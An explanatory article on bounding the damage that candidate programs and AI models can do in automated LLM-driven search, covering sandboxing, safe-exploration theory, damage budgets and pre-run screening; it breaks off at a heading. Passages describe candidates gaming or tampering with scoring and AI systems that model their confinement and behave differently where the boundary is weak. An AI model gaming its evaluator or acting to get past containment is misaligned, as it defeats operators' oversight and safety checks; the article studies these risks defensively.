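# Bounded damage in automated search: sandboxing, rejecting and containing candidate programs and AI models

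## Automated search and the harm a bad candidate can do

Automated search designs programs, and more recently AI models, by trial and error. A generator proposes a new version of a program, a computer runs it, and a scoring procedure measures the result. The search keeps the better versions and bases its next proposals on them. No person chooses the individual steps. In many searches since 2023, the generator has been a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. These searches have found better mathematical constructions, scheduling rules and code for graphics chips. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 of them and defines them by four parts: a task with an evaluator, a store of programs, one or more LLMs that rewrite those programs, and a rule for choosing which programs the LLM sees next.

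A candidate is a version that the search has proposed but not yet accepted. The evaluator is the code or apparatus that runs a candidate and scores it. Most candidates are bad, usually only in that they are slow or give wrong answers. But because a candidate is a program running on a real machine, it can also erase data or send messages to other computers. People who run searches therefore put candidates in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The boundary is everything that separates a run from the systems it must not affect, including the sandbox, network rules and credentials (the passwords and keys within the run's reach). The boundary can be poor even if the sandbox is well built, for example when the sandbox contains a working database password.

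### A search for a faster sorting routine

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for a rented version of Google DeepMind's search system, uses sorting as its worked example. The user supplies a working sorting routine and marks the part that the LLM may rewrite. The example limits the search to 250 programs, eight at a time, and one day. A worker on the user's side collects each new version the LLM produces, locks it so that no other worker scores the same program, runs it and measures the time. The system always maximises the score, so the worker submits the time as a negative number, and a run of 12.45 milliseconds scores −12.45. Versions with better scores are more likely to become the parents of later ones. The evaluator also has to check that the list comes out in order, because a program that returned the list unchanged would get the best time.

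Many of the 250 will fail to compile or will sort wrongly, and those do no damage. Others might do damage through ordinary programming mistakes, without any malicious intent. Suppose one version swaps two neighbouring items whenever the left one is greater than or equal to the right one, and repeats until a pass makes no swap. It never finishes on a list with two equal items, because it keeps swapping them. Another version handles long lists by writing sorted pieces to temporary files and merging them, but a bug in its loop makes it write the same piece repeatedly until the disk is full. A third merges the pieces correctly but then cleans up by deleting every file in the working folder, including the test lists.

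Google Cloud tells users to limit every run to 30 minutes at most and, if a run is cut off, to submit a heavy penalty score (−100,000, for instance) with a note on what went wrong. This limits the time lost to endless loops. If all 250 candidates hung, running eight at a time, the search would lose a little under 16 hours. Without a cut-off, eight endless loops could occupy every place indefinitely. The cut-off would not stop a candidate from deleting the test lists, because a deletion takes milliseconds.

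### Why the bad candidates have to run

Nobody can reliably identify bad candidate programs by reading them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop, and a program's speed depends on the processor, memory and data as well as on its code. The people running the search also can't predict what the LLM will write. Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 points at which a search had set a new best score and gave an LLM the same prompt ten times at each. The new programs nearly always ran, almost never matched the original program's text, and reached a median of 76% of the original's score.

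Failed candidates also provide information that a search can use. In Google's walk-through for new users, the task is to find a program that packs 26 circles into a square. If the circles overlap, the evaluator returns a score of minus infinity with an explanation, which Google's model, Gemini, receives as part of its input for writing the next versions. In some fields, a search could hardly proceed without such feedback. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that first attempts at machine-learning competitions almost never ran without errors, because the datasets had quirks that the task descriptions left out. They therefore had the LLM debug each program until it worked.

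Searches differ, though, in how much they gain from their failures. On nine problems about mathematical bounds, Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source search system, with a much cruder method that draws programs independently from an LLM and keeps the best. With the same budget of $20 per problem, the crude method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, although it passes nothing on from one program to the next. It still had to run every program to find out which was best. So the main reason to run bad candidates is that their quality is unknown beforehand. Learning from their failures is a second reason, which matters much more in some fields than in others.

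Automated searches run many bad candidates. A typical search in Pelleriti and colleagues' collection produced about a hundred programs. The chain of parents from the winner back to the starting program had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on competitive-programming tasks. Most of the remaining effort went into dead-end branches. GEPA, one of the four search frameworks they studied, explicitly rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 programs.

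Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code a search added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. They treated this as wasted effort and did not look for dangerous code. Still, a file-deleting line that the search drops in one round could return in a later one, so dealing with a bad candidate once is not enough protection.

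### The condition

Bounded damage is the condition that the worst outcome of a run has a known, affordable limit. It breaks down into three requirements.

The harm any single run can do needs a cap. For the sorting search, this means limits on time, memory and disk space, and no access to files or machines whose loss would matter. The cap has to hold for the worst candidate the generator could produce, which may be far worse than any it has produced so far.

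A rejected candidate must also leave nothing behind. If each run does at most *c* harm and the next run starts from the same clean state, then *N* runs do at most *N* × *c* harm, and whoever would bear it can decide in advance whether the search is worth it. This bound can fail if changes persist between runs. For example, one candidate deletes a backup copy, which is a small loss while the original exists, and a later candidate deletes the original. Each deletion stayed under the cap, but together they destroyed the data. Leftovers can also distort the scores, since a process that an earlier candidate started, and nobody stopped, slows down the next routine under test. Only the record of the run is meant to persist, which includes the score and perhaps an error message for the LLM to read. Even this record carries information out of the sandbox, and the candidate can influence what it contains.

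Finally, an accepted candidate must be free of undetected harm, because the cap protects only the test machine. Once a sorting routine goes into a widely used library, it runs with other people's data and permissions, outside the sandbox's limits. Keeping a candidate that the search should have rejected is a false acceptance, and a good score is weak protection against it. When Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored contest programs on the contest organisers' private tests, they found that two of the four frameworks had overfitted their programs to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's program had improved on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones, while another framework gained 1,606. The sample was small (30 pairs of run and problem), and these programs were only worse than their public scores suggested, but a harmful side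 effect that the tests do not exercise would go undetected in the same way.

### From protected division to agents with a command line

Early systems kept candidates harmless by limiting what they could express. A candidate that can only do arithmetic, for example, cannot delete a file. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed genetic programming around 1990 and described it in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. His candidates were formulas in the shape of trees, and the search made new ones by swapping branches between two parents. Since a branch could land anywhere in a tree, Koza required every operation to accept any value that any other operation might return. Ordinary division is undefined when the divisor is 0, so he used protected division, which returns 1 in that case. A nonsensical formula then got a poor score instead of crashing the run. He also limited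 the depth of the trees.

Thomas Ray, an ecologist, took a different approach in Tierra, a system he described in 1991. His candidates were self-copying programs written in a machine language he designed, and they ran only on a virtual computer, which was simulated in software on a real one. Tierra did not score the programs, but those that copied themselves efficiently became common. Each program got a slice of processor time, so one stuck in a loop could not halt the rest. When memory filled up, a routine Ray named the reaper removed programs from the front of a queue, and programs that made errors moved closer to the front. Some programs evolved into parasites, which were short and used their neighbours' copying code. Ray said he invented a machine partly because of the risk that programs would escape, since they are inert data on any real computer.

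LLMs write in ordinary programming languages, which lack this protection. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which kept part of the earlier restraint by having the LLM rewrite only one function, often a few lines that rank the available options, inside a skeleton that people had written. About 150 evaluators ran the resulting programs and discarded any that exceeded their time or memory limits or returned invalid output. The work took on the order of a million samples. On the hardest problem, finding a large set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, four of 140 searches found the record set of 512. DeepMind later released code for FunSearch without the sandbox for running untrusted programs, so anyone who reuses it has to supply one.

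AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, widened what a search may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented it as an agent that edits code directly, and Google Cloud's version accepts multi-file programs in any language the user specifies. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, liken its loop to natural selection, in which the LLM supplies mutations and the evaluator measures fitness. Tests that need little compute can weed out candidates before more demanding tests begin. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version that returns only correct, top-ranked programs to the store. AlphaEvolve also handles failures differently from FunSearch. In Google Cloud's version, a program that overruns receives a penalty score and an explanation that can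 shape later versions.

In the walk-through, Google uses the word "sandbox" for a set-up in which candidates run on the user's own computer through exec(), Python's command for running text as code. But exec() by itself does not restrict what the code does, so a candidate can open any file that the user can open. Google also freezes the scoring code, so Gemini may not rewrite it, but this does not limit what a candidate does while it runs.

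Autoresearch, a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026, goes further and gives the loop to an agent, an LLM that can edit files and run commands. The agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. According to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, each experiment gets five minutes. If the run crashes, the agent attempts a few repairs and then gives up. If the result is better, it saves the change, and if the result is worse, it restores the earlier code with the version-control program git. It is instructed never to stop and ask a person. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a chart of one session with 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Restoring code with git undoes changes only to the files that git tracks, so any other changes a run made to the machine remain.

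Going back to small vocabularies would be safer but would have drawbacks. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that choosing the permitted operations for genetic programming is hard and has to be redone for each problem, whereas an LLM brings general knowledge of how people write code. Pelleriti and colleagues found that edits which added or removed an outside software library had the highest odds of raising the score, 3.58 times those of other edits. That figure rests on 104 edits in the one category where their automatic labelling did poorly against a human check, so it only tentatively suggests that the freedom that makes candidates dangerous also helps make them good.

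### Three sources of harm

Accidents, such as an endless loop or an overzealous cleanup, are the simplest case. They either have no effect on a candidate's score or lower it, so the search doesn't tend to produce more of them. As long as the generator and the task stay the same, the frequency of accidents in past runs is a fair guide to their frequency in future runs.

Other harm arises because it raises the score. A sorting routine may run faster by taking over every processor core and starving the other jobs on the machine, or by leaving out the checks that stop it from writing past the end of a list, which opens a security hole in every program that later uses it. In the extreme case, a candidate tampers with the scoring and leaves the sorting unchanged. Even if no one intends the harm, the search loop multiplies it by favouring high scores. FunSearch, for example, groups programs by their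 results and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* is a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. A group that scores *d* points more than another is therefore exp(*d*/*T*) times as likely to supply the next parent. FunSearch also divides its programs into separate populations. Every four hours, it empties the weaker half of these populations and restarts each from the best program of a surviving one. A harmful trick found by one candidate in a million can become common within a day, so past frequencies are of very little use for predicting future ones.

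The remaining source of harm is a system that models its own confinement, meaning that it represents the restrictions it is running under and chooses its actions accordingly. A sorting routine doesn't do this, but a candidate that is itself an AI model might, and so might an agent that proposes candidates. Ten thousand harmless runs are good evidence about accidents, but such a system could behave well where the boundary is strong and differently where it is weak. Containment means keeping a system's effects inside a boundary even if the system acts to get past it, so a sandbox that handles every faulty sorting routine may still fail to contain such a system. The location of the boundary also matters. FunSearch's LLM only returns text, which the evaluators then run, so a sandbox around the evaluators encloses everything that acts. In autoresearch, the proposer itself edits files and issues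 commands, so a sandbox around the candidate alone would leave the more capable of the two outside.

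## Working out whether the harm of a run is bounded

Before a search starts, someone has to decide whether the harm from its worst possible run would be acceptable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a test for this called bounded exploration. A learning system may act freely in a range of situations if people know that even the worst action there would do limited harm or leave damage that someone can repair. The paper gives the example of a quadcopter, which can try any manoeuvre well above the ground because a person or a backup program has time to take over if one goes wrong. The same manoeuvre a metre above the ground could wreck it. Enough altitude makes every manoeuvre safe without anyone having to judge them one by one, and a good sandbox does the same for candidate programs.

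Amodei and colleagues compared this with the common engineering practice of programming a fixed response to each known danger. A robot helicopter might climb automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but a system that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways to list. Candidate programs pose the same problem, because an LLM can write kinds of harmful programs that nobody has thought of.

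### Why learning theory assumes recoverable mistakes

In most mathematical work on learning by trial and error, researchers assume that no single mistake can do too much harm. They measure a learner by its regret, the difference between the reward that the best choices would have brought and the reward the learner collected. A good learner has sublinear regret, which means its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round falls towards zero. Many algorithms achieve this by trying every option at least once and treating untried options as promising. If no round can add more than one point of regret, trying each of 100 options ten times adds at most 1,000 points, which hardly matters over a million rounds. But if one option can add ten million points, trying it once can raise the average regret over those million rounds by ten points per round.

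A limit on the loss per round is not enough when actions change the learner's situation, because a single action could trap it in a bad situation permanently. In that case, theorists also assume either that someone resets the system at intervals or that the learner can get from any situation to any other.

Some such assumption is unavoidable, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and by then the outcome is permanent, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

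A learner can avoid trying dangerous actions if it has knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions, or if it can ask for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations can bring both its average regret and its rate of asking down to zero over time, without any resets. The mentor demonstrates a safe action in those situations. Automated search can rarely get such help, because it may produce a million programs and runs without a person at each step.

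The danger remains even under asymptotic optimality, a weaker goal than low regret. It requires only that, in every environment a computer could simulate, the learner eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Even a learner stuck in a trap meets this standard, because it has no better option left. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, if a learner meets the standard in its strong form, any given event, such as the learner's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently out of reach.

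The proof first shows that such a learner has to try everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after 100 tries. There is a possible environment that matches everything the learner has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st try. The learner has to do well in that environment too, so it can't give up, and it repeats every course of action without end. If one of them has a probability of at least ε of causing destruction each time, the chance of surviving m tries is at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. With ε at one in a thousand, 10,000 tries leave a survival chance of about 0.005%. The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

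This theorem does not apply to a sorting search that stops after 250 programs, because such a search is not guaranteed to find the best program in every conceivable environment. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a learner to stop exploring once further tests are unlikely to be worth the risk. They also call a learner incapacitated if it can no longer get itself destroyed, since a person or an autopilot unable to do so would have lost a great deal of ability. A sandbox is meant to impose this incapacity on a sorting routine, putting harmful events out of reach so that the search can try everything else.

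### When a single trial can be ruinous

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a learner with no mentor and no limit on its losses. In each round, it sees an input and either abstains or commits, which means applying a policy it already has. Abstaining earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner sees the result of committing only if it commits. In an automated search, committing corresponds to running a candidate, and abstaining corresponds to discarding it without running it.

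Past experience helps predict what will happen on the next input only if the two have something in common. Liaw and Plaut therefore represent each input as a point in space, with the most familiar input at the centre, where the policy works well. They assume that the reward from committing changes by at most L points per unit of distance (a Lipschitz condition). Committing on an input at distance r from the centre can then lose at most about L × r, so the possible loss is smaller for more familiar inputs.

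Their first theorem shows that one incautious try can make expected regret infinite. Suppose that committing earns 1 − L × distance and abstaining earns 0. A learner that always commits to its first input then has a regret of at least L × distance − 1. Its expected regret is at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite if the average distance is infinite. Later successes can't make up for this. The same holds for a learner that waits a fixed number of rounds before its first try, or that commits only with some fixed probability, because neither strategy takes account of how unfamiliar the input is.

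An infinite average can arise from ordinary-looking inputs. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. Yet three-quarters of the inputs lie at a distance of 4 or less, and a sample of ten would probably contain none beyond 32. No real computer can do infinite damage, and the theorem does not apply if the average distance is finite. But a milder problem remains whenever harm has a long tail, because rare cases then make up most of the average and we can learn little about them from typical runs.

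Their second theorem shows that caution has limits too. Suppose there are N rounds, every input lies at distance N from the centre, and the world is equally likely to be good or bad. Committing always earns 1 in the good world and 1 − L × N in the bad one. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart until it has committed once. If it ever commits, it loses L × N − 1 points half the time. If it never commits, it misses out on N points half the time. Either way, the average regret grows in proportion to N, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. With L = 1 and N = 1,000, the average regret is about 500 points for either choice.

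Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It abstains on every input farther from the centre than the natural logarithm of N, which is about 14 for a million rounds, so a single commitment loses at most about 14 × L points. It divides the trusted region into small cells and commits in each one until the results there show that committing loses on average. For any fixed source of inputs, its regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

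The guarantee is weak for a search of realistic length. With two-dimensional inputs, the main term of the bound is N^(3/4) × (ln N)^3. At a million rounds, this is about 83 million points, ignoring constants, whereas a learner that always abstained would miss at most one million. More dimensions make the bound worse. The proof also assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one source, that abstaining is safe, and that the learner knows L and the noise level in advance.

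The most important of these assumptions fails for candidate programs, because a small change in a program can have a large effect. If an edit drops one folder name from a path, a command that used to empty a temporary folder may empty the user's home folder. Successive candidates also aren't independent draws, since each builds on earlier ones. A candidate's resemblance to harmless programs therefore doesn't limit the harm it can do. Theorists usually assume a limit on losses, but here engineers have to build one, with a boundary that keeps the candidate from reaching anything worth more than a known sum.

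### Exploring against a safe baseline

If a search's losses are moderate, earlier gains can offset them. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that earns money from its website and wants to test new versions of its landing page. Its total earnings must never fall more than 10% below what the current page would have earned by then. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and has to discover their average rewards.

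Suppose the current page earns $1,000 a day. The company needs only $900 a day to meet its condition, so each day with the current page adds $100 to an allowance for experiments. A new page that earned nothing for a day would use up $900. After nine days with the current page, the company can therefore afford to try a new page for one day, even if it earns nothing.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option with the highest plausible average reward. Before trying it, the algorithm pessimistically estimates the allowance that would remain. If the estimate is negative, it uses the current page instead. A simpler method would save up the whole allowance before experimenting. In the worst case, that multiplies the regret by about 1/(α × μ), where α is the tolerated shortfall and μ is the average reward of the default option on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 0.1 and μ = 0.5,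 the factor is 20. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the regret, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues also prove that some added regret of this kind is unavoidable. In their simulations with five options and a 10% tolerance, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one without the constraint.

Good days can make up for failed experiments here because a bad day loses at most a day's revenue. If a new page leaked the customer database, nine good days would not make up for the harm. Liaw and Plaut point out that methods of this type generally need a limit on the damage per step and a default that beats the requirement by a known margin.

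How much protection a guarantee gives depends on its exact terms. When rewards are random, Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers average rewards and holds with high probability. The later paper *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead requires the rewards actually received to stay above the limit in every run, and names health care and investment as fields that need this. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers actions that change the state of the system. In that setting, returning to the default policy may not rebuild the allowance straight away, for instance because an earlier experiment has left the system in a state where the default does poorly. Restoring a clean state after every run avoids this problem.

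*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) presents an algorithm for settings where the learner cannot be reset. The algorithm explores unknown states until it risks exceeding a harm budget, then switches to a separate escape policy that returns it to known states as quickly as possible. Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's expected harm stays within the budget throughout learning. The proof assumes that the average harm of any step has a known upper limit and that the learner can get from any state to any other, so the guarantee does not cover settings where the learner can enter a state it cannot leave.

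### Listing what a run can harm

The operators of a particular search can list the things a run might harm and write down, for each one, the worst case, whether anyone could undo it, and what limits the loss. A list of things to protect is much shorter than a list of everything a program might do, so this approach avoids some of the difficulty that Amodei and colleagues saw in programming against each failure separately. The table shows a possible list for a search for a faster sorting routine.

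| What a run can harm | Worst case | Can anyone undo it? | Possible cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host (the machine running the candidate) | Damages the operating system | Yes, by reinstalling it from a saved copy | A machine with no other job |
| Data | Deletes the test lists or sends them elsewhere | Deletion, if a copy exists out of reach; disclosure, no | Only copies of data that could be public |
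| Credentials | Prints a password in an error message, which enters the run's record | The owner can cancel the password but can't reverse what others did with it | No passwords within reach, or short-lived ones with few rights |
| Outside parties | Overloads another company's server | Usually not | No network access |
| Equipment | Wears out a disk by constant writing | No, but someone can replace the disk | A limit on writing; cheap parts |
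| Compute budget | Uses up all the rented computing time | No | A time limit per run and a spending limit on the account |

Whether a harm is reversible often depends on the set-up. A deleted file can be restored only if a copy exists beyond the candidate's reach. Amodei and colleagues mention a formal reversibility criterion, under which a system is safe as long as it stays in states where it can reverse its actions. They also point out that timing matters, since a quadcopter may dive towards the ground only while it can still pull out.

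Damage to a computer's data can be undone if someone notices it while a good copy remains. Suppose a candidate changes a few numbers in the test lists. The saved originals help only if someone discovers the change before the backup system replaces them with the altered lists. Even if they do, the search may already have spent days building on false scores. Repairs also cost money, so reversible harm still belongs in the calculation. Disclosure is harder to deal with than deletion, because restoring a backup doesn't make people forget what they have read.

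### The damage budget

The next step is to put figures on the list. Let N be the number of runs and D_in the harm that a run does inside its boundary, including the cost of cleaning up. Let p be the probability that a run causes a breach, an effect outside the boundary that nobody authorised, and D_out the harm of one breach. The expected total harm is then

N × (D_in + p × D_out).

Suppose a search makes a million runs, about the scale of FunSearch. Each run costs one cent in computing time and repairs and has a one-in-a-million chance of a breach, which would cost $5 million. The harm inside the boundary comes to $10,000. A million runs would produce one breach on average, so the expected harm from breaches is $5 million. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from an event that probably wouldn't occur in the first 10,000 runs.

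The average also doesn't show how much the possible outcomes vary. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In the other 37% of cases, the search costs $10,000 and looks safe. There is a 26% chance of two or more breaches, which would cost at least $10 million, and a 2% chance of four or more. Bounded damage concerns the worst outcome, so an operator who could not survive a $5 million loss should not accept this search based on its average.

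Halving either p or D_out saves an expected $2.5 million, while halving D_in saves only $5,000. D_out is easier to establish than p because it depends on what a breach could reach, which the operator can partly decide. A value for p has to come from evidence, and convincing evidence for a very small p is hard to get.

### What a record of clean runs proves

A long series of runs without a breach is the obvious evidence that a breach is unlikely. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of a breach, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n clean runs, we can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that no participant in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific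 underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

After 10,000 clean runs, p could still be as high as 0.0003. At that rate, a search with a million runs would have 300 breaches, which would cost $1.5 billion at $5 million each. To support the figure of one in a million, the operator would need three million clean runs, three times as many as the search itself contains.

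The true probability may be far below the limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects nobody has seen look more frequent than they are. The 300 breaches are therefore a possibility the evidence doesn't rule out, rather than a forecast. There may be good engineering reasons to believe that p is much lower, such as the absence of any network connection, but the belief then rests on those reasons, and the 10,000 clean runs add little to it.

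A record is also only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no cases of harm to ask how thorough the methods for detecting it were, and the same question applies to breaches. If the monitoring catches only one breach in ten, 10,000 runs with no detected breach are compatible with a p of 0.003, or 3,000 breaches in a million runs.

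### Why the breach probability changes during a search

The rule of three applies only if every run is an independent draw with the same p. This is doubtful even for an LLM that only answers questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis, differs between queries. The highest probability found rises predictably with the number of queries, so a small test can miss the queries most likely to cause the behaviour. They used this pattern to forecast unwanted behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

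*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for a similar forecast. If a share F of all queries has a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − F^n. With F at 99.99% and n at 10,000, this chance is 63%. The paper checked the formula on 7,725 queries (309 questions in 25 wordings each) and found that risk estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted the results for the rest. Both groups of queries came from the same pool, though, and the formula assumes new queries resemble the tested ones.

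Candidates in a search inherit code from their parents, and the same LLM wrote most of it, so they are not independent draws from a fixed pool. A flaw in one is likely to turn up in its relatives, so clean runs prove less than they would if the candidates were independent. Suppose 10,000 candidates belong to ten families, and all members of a family behave alike at the boundary. If every run is clean, the runs count as only ten observations, and the 95% upper limit on the share of families that would cause a breach is about 26%.

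Shared flaws also concentrate the damage. A search might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting a flawed routine that would cause 1,000 breaches over a million runs. The average is still one breach per search, as in the damage budget above, but the chance of any breach drops from 63% to 0.1%. If the flaw appears, the loss is $5 billion instead of $5 million. An operator might run such searches for years without a breach and conclude that they were safe.

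Selection can also make p rise during a search, because it spreads harmful tricks that raise the score, such as a breach that gives a program the test answers. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits such a leak and that share doubles each generation. After about 20 generations, nearly all candidates exploit it, and the candidates behind the early clean runs have disappeared from the population. Leaks that can raise a candidate's score are therefore the most urgent to close.

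### Capping the cost of a breach

Because of these problems, limiting D_out is more useful than accumulating more clean runs. Suppose the operator of the million-run search wants at most a 1% chance of any breach. Then p must be at most about one in a hundred million. By the rule of three, showing this would take around 300 million clean runs, which would cost $3 million at a cent each, and the result would hold only if later candidates behaved like those tested. Deliberately testing the boundary can find weaknesses much faster than waiting for accidents, but it doesn't give a trustworthy value of p for candidates that don't exist yet.

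Now suppose the operator moves the search to a separate account with no passwords to other systems and only copies of public data, so that a breach costs $5,000. If p is one in a million, the expected harm from breaches falls from $5 million to $5,000. If p is the highest value consistent with 10,000 clean runs, 300 breaches cost $1.5 million instead of $1.5 billion. That may still be too much, and a limit per breach does not protect against a flaw that thousands of candidates share.

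A cap on the total harm is stronger. If everything that breaches could reach is worth a total of $50,000, and nobody replaces what they destroy during the search, the million runs can cost at most $60,000, including the $10,000 of harm inside the boundary. This holds for any value of p, whether or not the breaches are independent or the search favours them. A spending limit on the whole account works the same way, but a spending limit on each run does not.

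The cap is only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of what a breach could reach. A forgotten password on a neighbouring machine could give access to a third machine, and D_out would then include whatever is stored there. Harm to outside parties is the hardest to cap, because an operator can't set a spending limit on other people's losses. If a run has a route to outside systems and nobody knows the worst outcome there, the operator can learn little about that risk from clean runs elsewhere. This situation resembles the one in Liaw and Plaut's second theorem, where every input is far from anything familiar. The operator can abstain or remove the route.

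## Screening candidates before they run

Besides limiting the harm a run can do, an operator can reduce the number of bad runs by rejecting some candidates beforehand. A screen checks a candidate's text or compiled form without running it. Some screens take milliseconds, while others need a mathematical proof that may be hard to find. Operators usually apply the fast screens first, so that fewer candidates reach the slow ones.

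Three versions of the sorting routine show what each check can catch. The broken candidate lacks a closing bracket. The networked candidate sorts correctly, but its first line imports a networking library that the routine never uses. The LLM copied that line from a larger program. The looping candidate, from the earlier example, keeps swapping two equal items and never finishes.

### Grammar, types and allow-lists

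A parser works out the structure of a program from the rules of the language, and a compiler then translates the program into instructions for the machine. A broken candidate fails here, so the search spends almost no computation on it. But a program that deletes every file in a folder can be grammatical, so parsing offers little protection. These checks rarely reject a valid program, but they can if the LLM writes in a newer version of the language than the evaluator supports. Every candidate that uses the new notation then fails until someone notices.

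A type checker tests whether each operation receives the right type of value. It would reject a routine that tried to divide a word by a number, a problem Koza avoided by making every operation accept every value. It also rejects some programs that would work, such as one with a type error in a branch that never runs, but this does little harm because the LLM can usually fix the error in its next proposal. Type checking adds little safety, since a command to delete a file passes the check whatever file it names.

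An allow-list specifies the operations and libraries a candidate may use, and the screen rejects any candidate that uses others. This is safer than listing forbidden items because nobody has to think of every danger. The networked candidate fails this screen if the list contains no networking library. But a Python program can assemble a library's name while it runs, so a screen that only searches the text may miss an import. Permitted operations can also do damage. For example, a candidate allowed to write files can fill the disk.

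A wrong refusal does more harm here than in parsing or type checking. An allow-list refuses every candidate that uses an unlisted library, so if the best solution needs one, the search won't find it, however many extra proposals it makes. If the list instead refused a random fifth of all good candidates, the search could make up for it with 25% more proposals. The danger from unlisted libraries is real if Pelleriti and colleagues are right that adding or removing a library is the kind of edit most likely to raise the score.

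Allow-lists also work for candidates that are AI models. Many models are stored in Python's pickle format, which can call functions during loading, so opening a model may run someone else's code. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a tool that analyses a machine-learning library, generates a loading policy for its models and blocks any function the policy does not permit. The tool stopped every malicious model in the paper's dataset because the policies did not permit the dangerous functions those models relied on. A model that passes this check can still behave harmfully when used.

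### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it to work out what it could do on any input. A widely used example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, where a faulty program could crash the whole machine. The verifier accepts a program only if it can establish that the program finishes, stays within its permitted memory and leaks no kernel data. To do this, it follows the paths through the program and tracks what each value could be. If a program looks up an entry in a table of ten and the verifier can establish only that the position is between 0 and 15, it rejects the program, even if the position never exceeds 9 in practice.

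In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), Zheng, Ji and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections from forum questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. In 191 cases, the program had a bug. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct, and the compiler, the environment or the verifier needed fixing. Since the sample contains only rejections, it doesn't show what share of safe programs the verifier rejects.

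Better analysis can reduce wrong refusals without letting more bad programs through. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) traces some wrong refusals to unsafe code in branches that no run can reach. Its modified verifier accepted five safe programs that the standard one refused, and it still refused all 1,514 programs in the kernel's tests that should be refused.

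Long programs are a harder problem because the verifier stops after examining a million instructions. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row can produce about a million paths (2^20), so even a short program can exceed the limit. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers made because the verifier had refused a safe program. In 27 of them, the developers split a large program into smaller ones. One system, BMC, ended up as seven linked programs. A person can recognise a wrong refusal and work around it, but an automated search may discard the idea.

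Automated search can still succeed under a strict screen. *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes K2, which looks for shorter or faster versions of existing kernel programs. K2 makes small random changes to a program and runs the result on test inputs. If the new program passes, K2 uses formal logic to check that it is safe and behaves the same as the original. When this check finds an input on which the candidate misbehaves, K2 adds that input to its tests, so similar candidates fail early. K2 shrank 19 programs by 6–26%, and all its final programs passed the kernel's own verifier. K2 can use the original program as an exact specification of correct behaviour, an advantage most searches lack.

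### AlphaEvolve's validation tier

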